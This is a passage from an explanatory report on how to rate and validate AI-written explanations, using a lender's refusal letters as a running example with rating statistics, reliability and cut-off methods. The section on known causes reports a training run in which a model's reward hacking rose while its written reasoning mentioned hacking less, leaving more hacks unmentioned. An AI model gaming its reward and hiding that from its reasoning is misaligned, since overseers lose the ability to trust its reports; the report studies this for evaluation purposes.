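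The lender could instead report the share of letters that score 4 or above. Relabelling does not affect this figure, and managers can understand it without statistical training. However, a 3 counts the same as a 1, so the figure would not change if the worst letters improved from useless to middling. Norman warns that reducing scores to pass and fail can greatly weaken a test's ability to detect differences. If quality follows a bell curve and the dividing line is in the middle, detecting a small difference takes about 57 per cent more letters than with exact measurements of quality. The lender must also choose the passing grade and the share of letters that must reach it.

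Ordinal regression keeps all the grades without assuming equal steps. It treats quality as a continuous quantity that reviewers cut into grades at certain thresholds, and estimates the thresholds from the scores. In one common version,

P(grade i) = Φ(threshold i − quality) − Φ(threshold i−1 − quality)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that is below a point. Five grades need four thresholds, which can be any distance apart.

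*What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) simulated ratings of AI-written text based on real datasets. An ordinal model detected differences between systems about as well with 50 texts as a model that assumed equal steps between ratings did with 100. The simulated ratings followed the ordinal model's own assumptions, which probably gave it an advantage. For the lender, the bigger problem is that the ordinal model's estimate of quality has no natural unit, so it cannot be compared with a cut-off of 4.0. The lender would have to convert the estimate into something like the chance that a letter gets at least a 4.

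### Separating the letter from the reviewer

A many-facet Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, estimates the quality of the letters and the strictness of the reviewers together. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies one to people's ratings of summaries. In the loan case, the model would be

log(P(grade c + 1) / P(grade c)) = quality of letter − severity of reviewer − difficulty of criterion − threshold c

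Suppose a letter has a quality of 1, and the difficulty and threshold are both 0. A lenient reviewer with a severity of −0.5 is about 4.5 times as likely to give the higher of the two grades as the lower. For a strict reviewer with a severity of 0.5, the ratio is 1.6.

The estimates can be converted back to the original scale. In a study of essays by language learners, *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) calculates a "fair average", the score to expect from a rater of average severity. This would help the lender if it divided the letters among its reviewers, because a letter would no longer score lower just for having gone to the strictest one. The reviewers would need to score some letters in common, or the model could not separate a reviewer's strictness from the quality of the letters they received. When all three reviewers score every letter, the correction adds less,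 because the same reviewers already contribute to every plain average.

The model also cannot show that a whole panel is too strict, because it estimates each reviewer's severity relative to the others. A fair average from three harsh reviewers is still a harsh score, so the lender would have the same problem with its cut-off.

The model also makes assumptions about how people rate. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that many versions assume a rater is equally severe on every item, early or late in the sequence, and that simpler versions assume all raters are equally consistent. A reviewer who is harsh only about student loans, or who becomes harsher towards the end of the afternoon, violates the first assumption. More flexible versions relax these assumptions but have more quantities to estimate, and 150 scores may be too few to estimate them well.

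The thresholds can also be used to check the grades. They should rise from one grade to the next. If they don't, at least one grade is never the most likely choice at any level of quality, so a five-point scale may not have five working grades. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) found this problem in *Rating the Raters*, where nine AI models rated social media comments for hate speech. On the question about violence, the thresholds were out of order even though Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758, so high agreement doesn't guarantee that the grades work as a scale. If the lender found such a grade, it could rewrite the grade's anchor or merge the grade with a neighbouring one.

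### When readability makes up for faithfulness

Averaging across criteria is also a problem because a point of clarity may not be worth the same as a point of accuracy, even if the steps within each scale are equal.

In *AI Explainability Scorecard*, Novack (2025) rates types of AI model from 1 to 5 on five criteria and averages the scores. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published the scorecard. Novack is a product manager at Aiceberg, which helps businesses add explainability to their AI systems. In the table, accessibility means how easily people can obtain and use an explanation, and optimization clarity means how much it helps engineers improve the system.

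| | Faithfulness | Comprehensibility | Consistency | Accessibility | Optimization clarity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-nearest neighbours, which compares each case with similar past ones | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.8 |
| Language models with a second model that finds similar past outputs | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Neural networks | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Large language models | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3.0 |
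| Transformers | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.6 |

Large language models score higher overall than transformers because their explanations are easy to read and obtain, although Novack gives them lower marks for both faithfulness and consistency. The comparison is odd because most large language models are transformers. The two rows actually compare two kinds of explanation, the reasoning that a model writes out in words and the technical analysis of its inner workings.

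The ranking depends on an unstated decision to count all five criteria equally. If faithfulness and consistency count double, transformers lead by 2.71 to 2.57. Novack says that a healthcare model should score high on those two criteria and that teams should balance the criteria to suit the context, but the overall scores do not reflect this.

The marks have little support, because Novack gives a short reason for each but names no raters and no scoring procedure. Language models paired with a second model get a 3 for faithfulness, even though Novack says the second model does not reflect the first one's internals. The scorecard defines faithfulness as accuracy about the model's true reasoning, so a lower mark would have been easy to defend. Novack recommends this arrangement as a practical route to transparency, and the line of business of Novack's employer is relevant here.

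Ethayarajh and Jurafsky object to unweighted averages over criteria because these treat every criterion as equally important. They suggest also asking raters which system they prefer overall, which leaves the weighing to the raters. For the loan letters, reviewers would then again give most weight to how well an explanation reads, because they can't see whether it is faithful.

### Setting a minimum on each criterion

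Testing specialists call a rule compensatory if strengths can offset weaknesses, and conjunctive if a candidate must reach a minimum on every part. Only k-nearest neighbours and neural networks would pass a rule requiring at least 3 on each of Novack's criteria. Language models with a second model would fail on accessibility, despite having a higher average than neural networks. With a conjunctive rule, the lender also does not have to decide how much clarity makes up for losing a point of accuracy.

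*MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) proposes a scheme for recording how a team tests an AI system and decides whether to release it. Its rule requires the average over all criteria to reach a threshold and each criterion to reach its own floor. If the team uses both an AI judge and human reviewers, each set of scores must meet both conditions separately. The team sets the threshold and floors itself, and should do so before it sees the scores so that it can't choose floors to fit them.

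Komarla and Szymanski tried the scheme on a system that turns sentencing statistics into reports for legal claims of racial disparity in California. An AI judge scored 30 reports on nine criteria from 0 to 1, and the overall average was 0.92. The researchers had set no minimum scores in advance, but they point out that the system would have fallen below a minimum of 0.80 on two criteria, comparing statistical methods (0.74 on average) and stating the limits of the data (0.75). They decided to revise the system instead of releasing it.

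Scores from different raters can also offset each other. The human reviewers' average on the limits of the data was 0.96. Averaging that with the judge's 0.75 gives about 0.86, which would be above the floor and hide the disagreement.

Noise in the human scores can easily decide whether a system meets a floor. On three criteria, all about sample size, the three reviewers' scores averaged 0.80, the same as the suggested floor. Alpha among them was only 0.08, and Komarla and Szymanski considered the reviewers' scores too unreliable to use. If one reviewer had been slightly harsher, the system could have fallen below the floor on all three criteria.

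Each extra minimum makes a good system more likely to fail by chance. Suppose an assistant is good enough on every criterion, but random error leaves it a 95 per cent chance of reaching each minimum. If the errors are independent, its chance of missing at least one minimum grows quickly as more are added.

| Number of minimums | Chance of failing by noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 9 | 37% |
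| 18 | 60% |

If nine criteria each have separate minimum scores for an AI judge and for human reviewers, the assistant must meet 18 minimums. Even with only nine, it would need a 99.4 per cent chance of meeting each one to keep the risk of missing any at 5 per cent, assuming the results are independent. The real risk is usually lower, because a halo effect or a strict reviewer tends to push several scores down together. But each minimum uses the scores for a single criterion, which are noisier than an average over all the criteria.

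In return, minimums make it harder for a bad system to pass. An assistant whose letters are charming but inaccurate can pass on its average every time, whereas with a minimum for accuracy it would pass only when raters happened to score its accuracy too high. The lender could reject fewer good assistants by setting minimums only for faults that it would never let other strengths make up for, such as false reasons or citations that don't support the claim. It could then collect extra scores on those criteria and let clarity and tone offset each other.

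## Whether high ratings go with better explanations

The fourth premise is that the lender's average rating tracks the property it is meant to measure. If that property is whether the letters give the real reasons, or whether they help anyone, the lender has to compare its ratings with evidence that doesn't come from asking people how good an explanation seems. Researchers who have made such comparisons have usually found that the two are weakly related, though several of the studies were too small to measure the relationship well.

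### Four kinds of independent evidence

One way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps readers predict the model's behaviour. The lender could show people some refusals with their letters, then ask them which new applications the model will refuse, or whether changing one fact in an application will change the decision. If people predict better with the letters than without them, they have learned something about the model from the letters, but they might still be wrong about its reasons. If people in the postcodes that the model penalises also tend to have high debts, readers who wrongly believe that it penalises debt will predict many refusals correctly.

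A more direct test of faithfulness is to change a stated cause, such as the applicant's debt, and see whether the output changes. This can show that the debt mattered, but not that the applicant understood the letter. It can also miss a real cause if another fact alone is enough for a refusal.

The lender could instead check whether the letters help people make better decisions. If appeals staff overturn more mistaken refusals when they have the letters, then the letters are useful for appeals. They might still not be faithful, like the heat maps that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined.

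Finally, researchers can compare ratings with the accuracy of the judgements being explained. The lender can wait two years and see which borrowers repaid. This tests the scoring model's judgements but not its explanations, because a correct judgement can come with invented reasons. The lender also never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

A faithful table of 300 numbers would pass the test of changing a cause but probably fail the prediction test. The lender therefore has to choose the evidence that matches its definition of a good explanation.

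### How noise limits a correlation

A weak correlation between ratings and independent evidence may mean that raters respond to the wrong things. It may also mean only that one of the measurements is noisy. If the random errors in the two measurements are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they increase the variance of each measurement but add nothing to the covariance between them. It follows that

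observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of evidence)

Since a true correlation cannot exceed 1, the highest observed correlation to expect is the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Three of the lender's reviewers, each with a reliability of 0.2, have a joint reliability of 0.43. If a prediction test has a reliability of 0.60, this maximum is √(0.43 × 0.60), or 0.51. An observed correlation of 0.25 would then be about half the maximum.

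Dividing by the cap estimates how strongly the ratings and the evidence would correlate if both were free of error. But the lender uses noisy ratings to decide whether to release its assistant, so the uncorrected correlation is the better guide to how much it can learn from them. The formula also fails if the errors in the two measures are related. If the same people rate the letters and take the prediction test, a careless afternoon could lower both sets of scores and make the correlation too high.

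### Predicting a model and deciding with its help

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether explanations helped people predict the outputs of two models. One model judged whether a film review was positive, and the other judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Thirty-two students with some training in computing or statistics gave over 2,100 answers, first without explanations and then with them. Sometimes they predicted the output for a new case, and sometimes they saw a case with its output and predicted the output for an edited version. The study used equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs so that students could not do well by working out the right answer and ignoring the model.

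Most of the five kinds of explanation made no clear difference to accuracy. But lists of facts with weights raised it by about 11 percentage points on the income data, and comparisons with a typical example raised it by about 10 points on edited cases. The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on how well it showed the reasons for an output. A package that combined four kinds was among the highest rated but produced no clear gain in accuracy.

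Hase and Bansal then checked whether students who gave an explanation a higher rating were more likely to predict the edited case correctly. For film reviews, the 95 per cent interval for the difference in accuracy between a rating of 4 and a rating of 5 was −2.9 to +5.2 percentage points. For incomes, it was −2.6 to +5.3. They found no evidence of a link, but noted that this does not prove there is none. An effect near the top of either interval would be useful to a lender, since 5 points per step adds up to about 20 between a 2 and a 6. On the income data, the weighted lists had the highest average rating and were also the only explanations that clearly helped.

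*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) treats a positive link between prediction tests and people's ratings of usefulness as established, and on that basis uses a trained model in place of human readers. The results from Hase and Bansal are too uncertain to support that.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to decide, from 24 photographs of meals, whether fat made up at least a certain share of each meal's nutrients. A simulated AI also gave an answer for each meal and was right three times in four. It explained its answers by showing four similar meals for half the photographs, and by listing the ingredients it had supposedly recognised for the other half.

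Of the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, 63 per cent preferred the ingredient lists to the similar meals, and 65 per cent trusted them more. But when the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer only 48 per cent of the time with ingredient lists, compared with 63 per cent with similar meals. When the AI was right, people did about equally well with either kind. Choosing between the explanations by their ratings would therefore have made the AI's mistakes harder to catch.

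Another 183 people had to predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own. Of these, 62 per cent preferred the similar meals, and the group predicted equally well with either kind of explanation. These results differed from those of the decision task, even though the meals and explanations were nearly the same. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people who only have to decide can skip a demanding explanation and accept the AI's answer, while people who have to predict that answer cannot. They repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

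Ratings did agree with performance when explanations were compared with no explanations. People who saw either kind of explanation found the AI more helpful than people who saw only its answers, and were right more often, 74 per cent of the time against 68. Ratings may therefore distinguish some explanation from none, but not one competent design from another. The experiment cannot show whether explanations are faithful, because the AI was simulated and had no real reasons behind its answers. On faithfulness, Buçinca and colleagues cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani, who found that people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much with misleading explanations as with truthful ones that revealed the bias.

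### Forecasts that events proved right or wrong

The largest body of evidence comes from forecasting. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) used data from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. People wrote the forecasts and rationales, so this is not a study of AI explanations. Its advantage is that the outcomes are now known.

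Forecasters gave the probability of an event, such as the resumption of talks with North Korea, and could add their reasons. Karvetski and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). To allow for some questions being harder than others, they then compared each forecast with the median of other recent forecasts on the same question. If a forecaster said 10 per cent, the median was 30 per cent and the event did not happen, the scores are 0.01 and 0.09, and the forecaster beat the crowd by 0.08.

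In the final season, other forecasters read some of the rationales and rated their usefulness from 1 to 5. The scale's anchors referred to a checklist from the tournament's training, which covered habits such as looking for comparable past events. Raters had made forecasts on the same questions, but they did not see the probability that went with each rationale. The analysis covers 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales.

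Average ratings correlated only weakly with forecast accuracy (0.07). They correlated more strongly with length, measured as the square root of the word count (0.62), but length had almost no relation to accuracy in the same rationales (−0.03).

Besides length, the raters tended to reward rationales that gave facts and to mark down those that relied on gut feeling or considered evidence for only one side. Rationales that gave facts did go with more accurate forecasts, and the other two kinds with less accurate ones. But the raters seem to have given these and other features the wrong weights. In a statistical model with 50 features of the reasoning plus length, extreme confidence was the strongest sign of a poor forecast, but it made almost no difference to the ratings. Length was the strongest predictor of high ratings, but it predicted slightly lower accuracy.

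Raters also disagreed with one another. Among 850 pairs of raters who had scored at least 100 of the same rationales, the average kappa was 0.24 on the five-point scale. When Karvetski and colleagues grouped the scores into 3 or below and above 3, the average kappa fell to 0.12, although the pairs still agreed 68.6 per cent of the time.

Disagreement between raters does little to explain why the correlation is only 0.07. The average correlation between two raters was 0.33, and each rationale had about 11 ratings. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the average rating a reliability of roughly 0.85, which by itself would allow a correlation of up to 0.92. The outcomes are a much larger source of noise, because a forecaster who correctly gives an event a 10 per cent chance will still look badly wrong one time in ten.

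To find out how much better a reader could do, Karvetski and colleagues had GPT-4o score every rationale for 60 patterns of reasoning. They then combined the scores into one number, using weights fitted to earlier seasons. They also tested both methods on a later experiment, in which forecasters gave ranges for quantities and other participants rated how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecasts.

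| Correlation with accuracy | Human ratings | AI-scored patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, single forecasts | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Tournament, forecasters' averages | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Later experiment, single forecasts | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Later experiment, forecasters' averages | 0.33 | 0.46 |

The AI model had two possible advantages in the tournament. It was given the forecast as well as the rationale, so it could detect mismatches between them. Its training data might also have included the outcomes of the events, which took place from 2011 to 2015. The later experiment removed this second advantage because its outcomes came after the training data ended. In that experiment, the human ratings did slightly better on single forecasts. The rubric may be one reason, because participants rated how much a rationale would help with a task they were about to do, rather than its use of a checklist.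 But the questions, the forecasters and the measure of accuracy also changed. Length was still the best single predictor of the ratings, with a correlation of 0.53.

The higher correlations for forecasters' averages are encouraging for the lender, which also averages many items before it decides, because averaging reduces the luck in the outcomes and the noise in the ratings. However, the forecaster-level correlation of 0.40 was measured across 141 people of varying skill, and a lender with one assistant has only one average to judge.

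The ratings were also better at separating weak rationales from the rest than at separating good ones from excellent ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the tournament rationales into nine equal groups by rating. Average accuracy rose from −0.10 in the lowest group to −0.05 in the third (a negative number means worse than the crowd). They found no significant difference in accuracy within the middle three groups or within the top three. In the later experiment, accuracy rose most among the lowest three groups but also rose within the middle three and the top three.

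The outcomes show whether a forecast was good, but not whether the rationale gave the forecaster's real reasons, so they cannot validate a score for the faithfulness of AI explanations. Length may also be a worse guide to accuracy in AI text. Forecasters who wrote longer rationales were somewhat more accurate on average (a correlation of 0.24 across the main tournament sample), perhaps because they took more trouble, whereas a language model can write a long rationale as easily as a short one.

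### Comparing ratings with automatic metrics

Asking people to make predictions or waiting for outcomes is slow, so developers often calculate metrics from the explanation itself. In a March 2026 study, Liedeker and colleagues compared seven such metrics with human ratings of 85 counterfactuals. Each counterfactual stated changes that would have made a model, for instance, call a poisonous mushroom edible or move someone to a different category of obesity or heart disease. The 167 participants each rated 12 counterfactuals, and the researchers averaged the answers to five questions into a combined rating.

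| Metric | What it calculates | Correlation with combined rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | How many facts change | Between −0.1 and 0.1 |
| Proximity | How large the changes are in total | Between −0.1 and 0.1 |
| Closeness | How far the changed case is from real cases | Between −0.1 and 0.1 |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed facts are to one another | Between −0.1 and 0.1 |
| Oracle score | How confidently two models put the changed case in its new category | Between −0.1 and 0.1 |
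| Trust score | How much nearer the changed case is to its new category than to any other | 0.307 |
| Completeness | How much of the weight of the most influential facts the changes cover | Between −0.1 and 0.1 |

Only the trust score was significantly related to the ratings, and it accounted for about 9 per cent of their variation. Combinations of metrics did little better. Most of the statistical models that Liedeker and colleagues trained on them predicted new ratings less accurately than guessing the average.

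The near-zero figures partly hide opposite patterns. For mushrooms, explanations with more and larger changes got lower ratings, with correlations between −0.38 and −0.64. For obesity, higher scores on three metrics, including diversity and completeness, went with higher ratings, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.52. For heart disease, there was no significant relation. Each of these sets had only 25 or 30 explanations, enough to detect large correlations reliably but not moderate ones.

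The direction of the results is also unclear. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so lower numbers meant better ratings. Liedeker and colleagues interpret a positive correlation as approval, which is correct only if they reversed the scale first, and they do not report doing so.

The participants did not necessarily fail to recognise good explanations, because the metrics may not be a correct standard for judging their ratings. A counterfactual that changes one fact is simpler than one that changes three, but it isn't any truer. Completeness is the metric closest to faithfulness, but it takes its list of influential facts from another explanation method, which could be wrong. Liedeker and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which popular faithfulness metrics, all calculated for feature attributions, agreed poorly and sometimes ranked methods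 in contradictory orders, so they cannot all be right.

Liedeker and colleagues used only counterfactuals for which the stated change reversed the model's output, a stricter test than any of the seven metrics. Participants were therefore comparing true statements about the model, so their ratings cannot show whether they would have marked down a false one. One of the five questions was also about the accuracy of the model's prediction, which is not a quality of the explanation. If the lender found that its reviewers' scores matched those of a program that counts the facts in each letter, it would learn that reviewers like letters with a certain number of facts.

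### When the text and the causes come apart

The most direct evidence about faithfulness comes from changing something and observing what the model does. In the sentence-deletion test by Levy and colleagues, readers did only slightly better than guessing on average. They were right 38 per cent of the time about text from DeepSeek-R1 but 21 per cent of the time about text from Qwen-3, which is worse than guessing. In Qwen's text, the sentences that looked important tended to be the wrong ones. Nobody scored above 48 per cent, although readers could see how the later sentence had changed and the top-scoring half earned a bonus. People who took longer or already knew about reasoning text did no better.

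These readers were asked to identify causes, not to give ratings, so the evidence about ratings is indirect. Still, if a rater can't tell which sentences affected the next one, it is hard to see what they could base a high faithfulness score on.

A small training run at Google, which was not part of any production model, shows that a model's written reasoning can change without its behaviour improving. Google analysed the run to estimate how training affects written reasoning, and looked at reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without properly doing the task. The findings come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

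During training, words connected with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in hacking-related words.

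Anyone who judged that model by its reasoning would have seen an improvement. The case shows what could happen if a lender trained its assistant on reviewers' ratings, though it involved no human ratings and so doesn't show how reviewers would have rated the text. For example, if reviewers gave low ratings to letters that mention the applicant's postcode, the assistant could learn to leave the postcode out. Its ratings would then rise, while the lender's scoring model would still refuse people because of where they live.

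### Calibrating ratings against known causes

The lender can test its own reviewers with letters it already knows to be true or false. It takes 200 past refusals, changes one fact at a time in each file, and reruns the scoring model until a single change reverses the decision. It sets aside refusals that no single change would reverse. For a random half of the rest, the lender writes a letter giving the decisive fact as the reason, and for the other half it gives a fact whose change made no difference to the decision. The two sets should match in length and tone, since the forecasting study suggests that reviewers will otherwise rate the longer letters higher.

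The lender also has to define a sound letter before anyone scores one. It could be one that names a fact which would have reversed the decision and gives no false reason. Levy and colleagues kept only clear cases. An AI judge scored the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. They counted a deletion as a cause if the score was 2 or below and as irrelevant if it was 8 or above. Leaving out the scores in between makes the labels more trustworthy but the test easier, so a lender that does the same should expect its reviewers to do worse on ordinary letters.

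The usual reviewers then score the letters with the usual rubric, ideally mixed in with their normal work and without knowing which letters are false. The lender groups the letters by average score, rounded to a whole number, and plots the share of sound letters in each group. These results are invented:

| Average score | Sound letters | Unsound letters | Share sound in the test | Share sound if 90% of all letters are |
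|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 18 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 8 | 22 | 27% | 77% |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 90% |
| 4 | 39 | 21 | 65% | 94% |
| 5 | 31 | 19 | 62% | 94% |

In the plot, the share of sound letters rises between scores of 1 and 4 and then levels off, so a low score is a useful warning but a 5 is no better than a 4. If reviewers could not tell true reasons from false ones, the line would be flat at 50 per cent. The estimates are uncertain, however. The 95 per cent interval for the 50 letters that scored 5 runs from about 49 to 75 per cent, and the interval for the 20 letters that scored 1 is also wide.

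The last column is there because half the test letters were false by design, and the lender's ordinary letters may be much better or worse than that. Let b be the share of ordinary letters that are sound, p the share of sound test letters that received a given score, and q the share of unsound ones that received it. Then

share sound at that score = b × p / (b × p + (1 − b) × q)

At a score of 4, p is 0.39 and q is 0.21. If b is 0.9, the result is 0.351 / 0.372, or 94 per cent, which is only 4 percentage points above the 90 per cent of all letters that are sound. The lender can estimate b by drawing a random sample of the assistant's real letters and checking the stated reasons by rerunning the model.

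The lender can also use that sample to check the test results, because false letters written for a test may be easier to catch than the assistant's own mistakes. If the sample contains enough unsound letters, the lender can plot those too and see whether the line has the same shape. It would have to repeat this check whenever the assistant changes, especially if the developer has trained the new version on reviewers' scores.

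## Where a cut-off comes from

The fifth premise is that the lender's cut-off of 4.0 separates acceptable explanations from unacceptable ones. Examiners have developed several procedures for choosing a cut-off, but designers of AI frameworks sometimes publish a number without using any of them.

### The Risk-Based AI Assurance Framework

*Risk-Based AI Assurance Framework* (Muhammad and Yow, March 2026) proposes a way to decide whether an organisation may deploy an AI system. An assessor first gives the system a risk score from 0 to 1, based on how likely and how serious a failure would be and on five other factors, such as the sensitivity of the setting. The assessor then calculates two indices, also from 0 to 1.

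The Traceability Adequacy Index, which covers process traceability, is the unweighted average of five scores: records of the data, records of the model and its settings, logs, control points such as deployment approvals, and successful reruns. The Explainability Adequacy Index is a weighted average of six scores.

| Component of the explainability index | Weight | What the assessor looks for |
|---|---|---|
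| Fidelity and faithfulness | 0.20 | Explanations match the model's actual behaviour |
| Stability | 0.15 | Small changes in the input don't change them unpredictably |
| Coverage | 0.15 | They are available for all relevant outputs |
| Comprehensibility | 0.15 | They help people make real decisions |
| Consistency | 0.15 | They stay much the same when developers retrain the model |
| Logging | 0.20 | An auditor can retrieve them later |

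Each index has a floor, which rises with the risk score.

| Risk score | Traceability floor | Explainability floor | If the system meets both | If it misses either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 or above (critical) | 0.80 | 0.75 | Deploy with continuous monitoring and audits | Block |
| 0.70–0.84 (high) | 0.70 | 0.70 | Deploy with controls | Block |
| 0.50–0.69 (moderate) | 0.60 | 0.60 | Pilot or controlled rollout | Sandbox |
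| 0.30–0.49 (low) | 0.50 | 0.50 | Limited or internal use | Sandbox |

(A system with a risk score below 0.30 has no floors, but the framework oddly allows it only in research.)

Requiring a pass on both indices is a strength, because excellent records can't make up for poor explanations. But within each index, a high score on one component can still offset a low score on another.

Two calculations, which Muhammad and Yow do not make, show what this can lead to. Both need only the published weights and floors.

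First, a critical-risk system that scores 0 for faithfulness and 1 for everything else has an explainability index of 4 × 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.80, which is above the floor of 0.75. The system could give the wrong reasons every time and still pass, as long as its explanations were stable, complete, easy to use, consistent and carefully logged. With a floor of 0.75, a component can fail a system by itself only if its weight is more than 0.25, and none of the six has that much. The traceability index has the same weakness, because a system that scores 0 on any one component and 1 on the rest gets exactly the floor of 0.80.

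Perfect scores on the other five components are unlikely, but a system with no faithfulness at all can pass without them. A critical-risk system needs a weighted average of about 0.94 on those five, and a high-risk system needs 0.875. Muhammad and Yow place their example of a credit-scoring system in the high-risk tier.

The second calculation uses one of the article's own scenarios, a biometric access system with strong evidence behind it. The system has a risk score of 0.88, a traceability index of 0.86 and an explainability index of 0.75, which is exactly on the floor, so the organisation may deploy it. If an assessor had scored faithfulness 0.1 lower, the explainability index would have fallen by 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.02, to 0.73, and the system would have been blocked. The article explains what each component covers but not what separates a 0.7 from a 0.8, so two careful assessors could easily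 differ by 0.1.

The tier boundaries are cut-offs too. If its risk score were 0.84 instead of 0.88, the same system would face floors of 0.70 and pass with 0.73. Muhammad and Yow let each organisation choose the weights in its risk score, so an organisation has some influence over which floors it must meet.

The evidence for the floors is thin. Muhammad and Yow apply the framework to five scenarios, which they describe as demonstrations, not production deployments. They report in the abstract that re-scoring gave stable and consistent decisions, but they don't say in the article who scored the systems or how many raters there were, and they give no second set of scores or agreement coefficient. The supplementary tables listed in the article consist of inputs, component scores and calculations. Readers can use these to check the arithmetic, but not whether another assessor would have chosen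 the same inputs. Muhammad and Yow do simulate uncertainty, but only for the risk score, not for the two indices.

Muhammad and Yow argue that riskier systems need stronger evidence. This is a good reason for floors that rise with risk, but it doesn't explain why a floor should be 0.75 rather than 0.65 or 0.85. They acknowledge that organisations may need to calibrate the floors against their own risk tolerance and audit results, and suggest studying whether the framework's verdicts predict later incidents. Kolli and colleagues similarly want experts to help calibrate any threshold in their tests of analytics agents before it can block a deployment.

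The framework also produces an overall "Assurance Adequacy Score", which combines the weaker index with the risk score and rises with both. A higher score can therefore reflect greater risk rather than better evidence. An intrusion-detection system with the same two indices scores 0.665 in a laboratory and 0.770 in a security operations centre, where it is riskier.

### How examiners set cut-offs

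Examiners usually begin with a written description of performance that is only just good enough. For the loan letters, "only just good enough" might mean that an applicant can name the main reason for the refusal but may have to read the letter twice. A panel then uses one of several methods to turn the description into a score.

The American psychologist William Angoff described the best-known method for setting a cut-off in 1971. Each panel member imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. On a test with four questions, one member's estimates of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3 add up to a cut-off of 2.5 marks. The panel's cut-off is the average of its members' cut-offs. Panels often discuss their estimates, look at how real candidates did and then estimate again.

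A rubric has criteria instead of questions, so the lender's panel would estimate the score that a barely acceptable letter would get on each criterion. If one member expects 4 for accuracy, 3 for clarity and 2 for completeness, that member's cut-off is their average, 3.0.

The main weakness of Angoff's method is its reliance on imagination. People find it hard to picture a borderline candidate and harder to estimate that candidate's chance of answering a question correctly. They tend to underestimate the difficulty of hard questions and overestimate the difficulty of easy ones. Discussion brings the estimates closer together, but this may be because members defer to a confident colleague. For letters, the panel must also guess how strict the reviewers will be.

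The bookmark method, which American test developers introduced in the 1990s, requires fewer estimates from the panel. The organisers use real candidates' results to arrange the questions from easiest to hardest in a booklet. Each panel member works through it and places a bookmark where a borderline candidate's chance of success would fall below a set level, usually two in three. A statistical model converts each bookmark's position into a level of ability, and the panel's cut-off is the average or median of those levels.

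The chance of two in three is a choice. In a simple Rasch model, changing it to one in two would lower the cut-off by 0.69 units (the natural logarithm of 2), even if every bookmark stayed where it was. Panel members may also disagree with the order of the questions. A lender could adapt the method by arranging letters from lowest to highest score and asking the panel where they become acceptable. But if a fluent letter with a false reason is near the top, a panel without access to the model will probably accept it, as the reviewers did.

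The borderline-group method uses real candidates. People who know the candidates' other work pick out those on the border, and the median test score of this group becomes the cut-off. For the lender, a second panel could read the letters without seeing their scores. Suppose it finds nine borderline letters, with average scores of 2.7, 3.0, 3.0, 3.3, 3.3, 3.7, 3.7, 4.0 and 4.3. The cut-off would be the median, 3.3.

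Such groups are often small, so a few cases can move the cut-off. If the panel had put two more letters in the group, both with scores of 4.0, the cut-off would have been 3.7. Panels also tend to call a case borderline when they don't know how good it is. Because those cases can be of any quality, a group full of them pulls the cut-off towards the middle of all the scores.

In the contrasting-groups method, the panel instead sorts candidates into those who are good enough and those who are not, again without seeing their test scores. The examiners then compare the two groups' scores and choose the cut-off that best separates them. The cut-off is only as good as the sorting, so if the panel judges letters by how well they read, the cut-off will separate them on that basis.

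Different methods commonly produce different cut-offs for the same test, and different panels using the same method can too. Any of these methods gives a lender a stated reason for its cut-off and a record of how much the panel members' own cut-offs differed. If those cut-offs ranged from 3.0 to 4.5, the lender should treat an average of 3.8 as very approximate.

### A cut-off from letters of known quality

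The contrasting-groups method suits the lender best, because the lender can sort letters by evidence and not by opinion. With the scores from the invented calibration test of 100 sound and 100 unsound letters, each possible cut-off would produce these mistakes:

| Lowest passing score | Sound letters that fail | Unsound letters that pass | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (every letter passes) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
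| 2 | 2 | 82 | 84 |
| 3 | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| 4 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| 5 | 69 | 19 | 88 |
| No letter passes | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Cut-offs of 3 and 4 each produce 70 mistakes. If one of the sound letters that scored 3 had scored 4 instead, a cut-off of 4 would have produced one fewer mistake than a cut-off of 3. The data therefore support a cut-off around 3 or 4 but don't show which is better.

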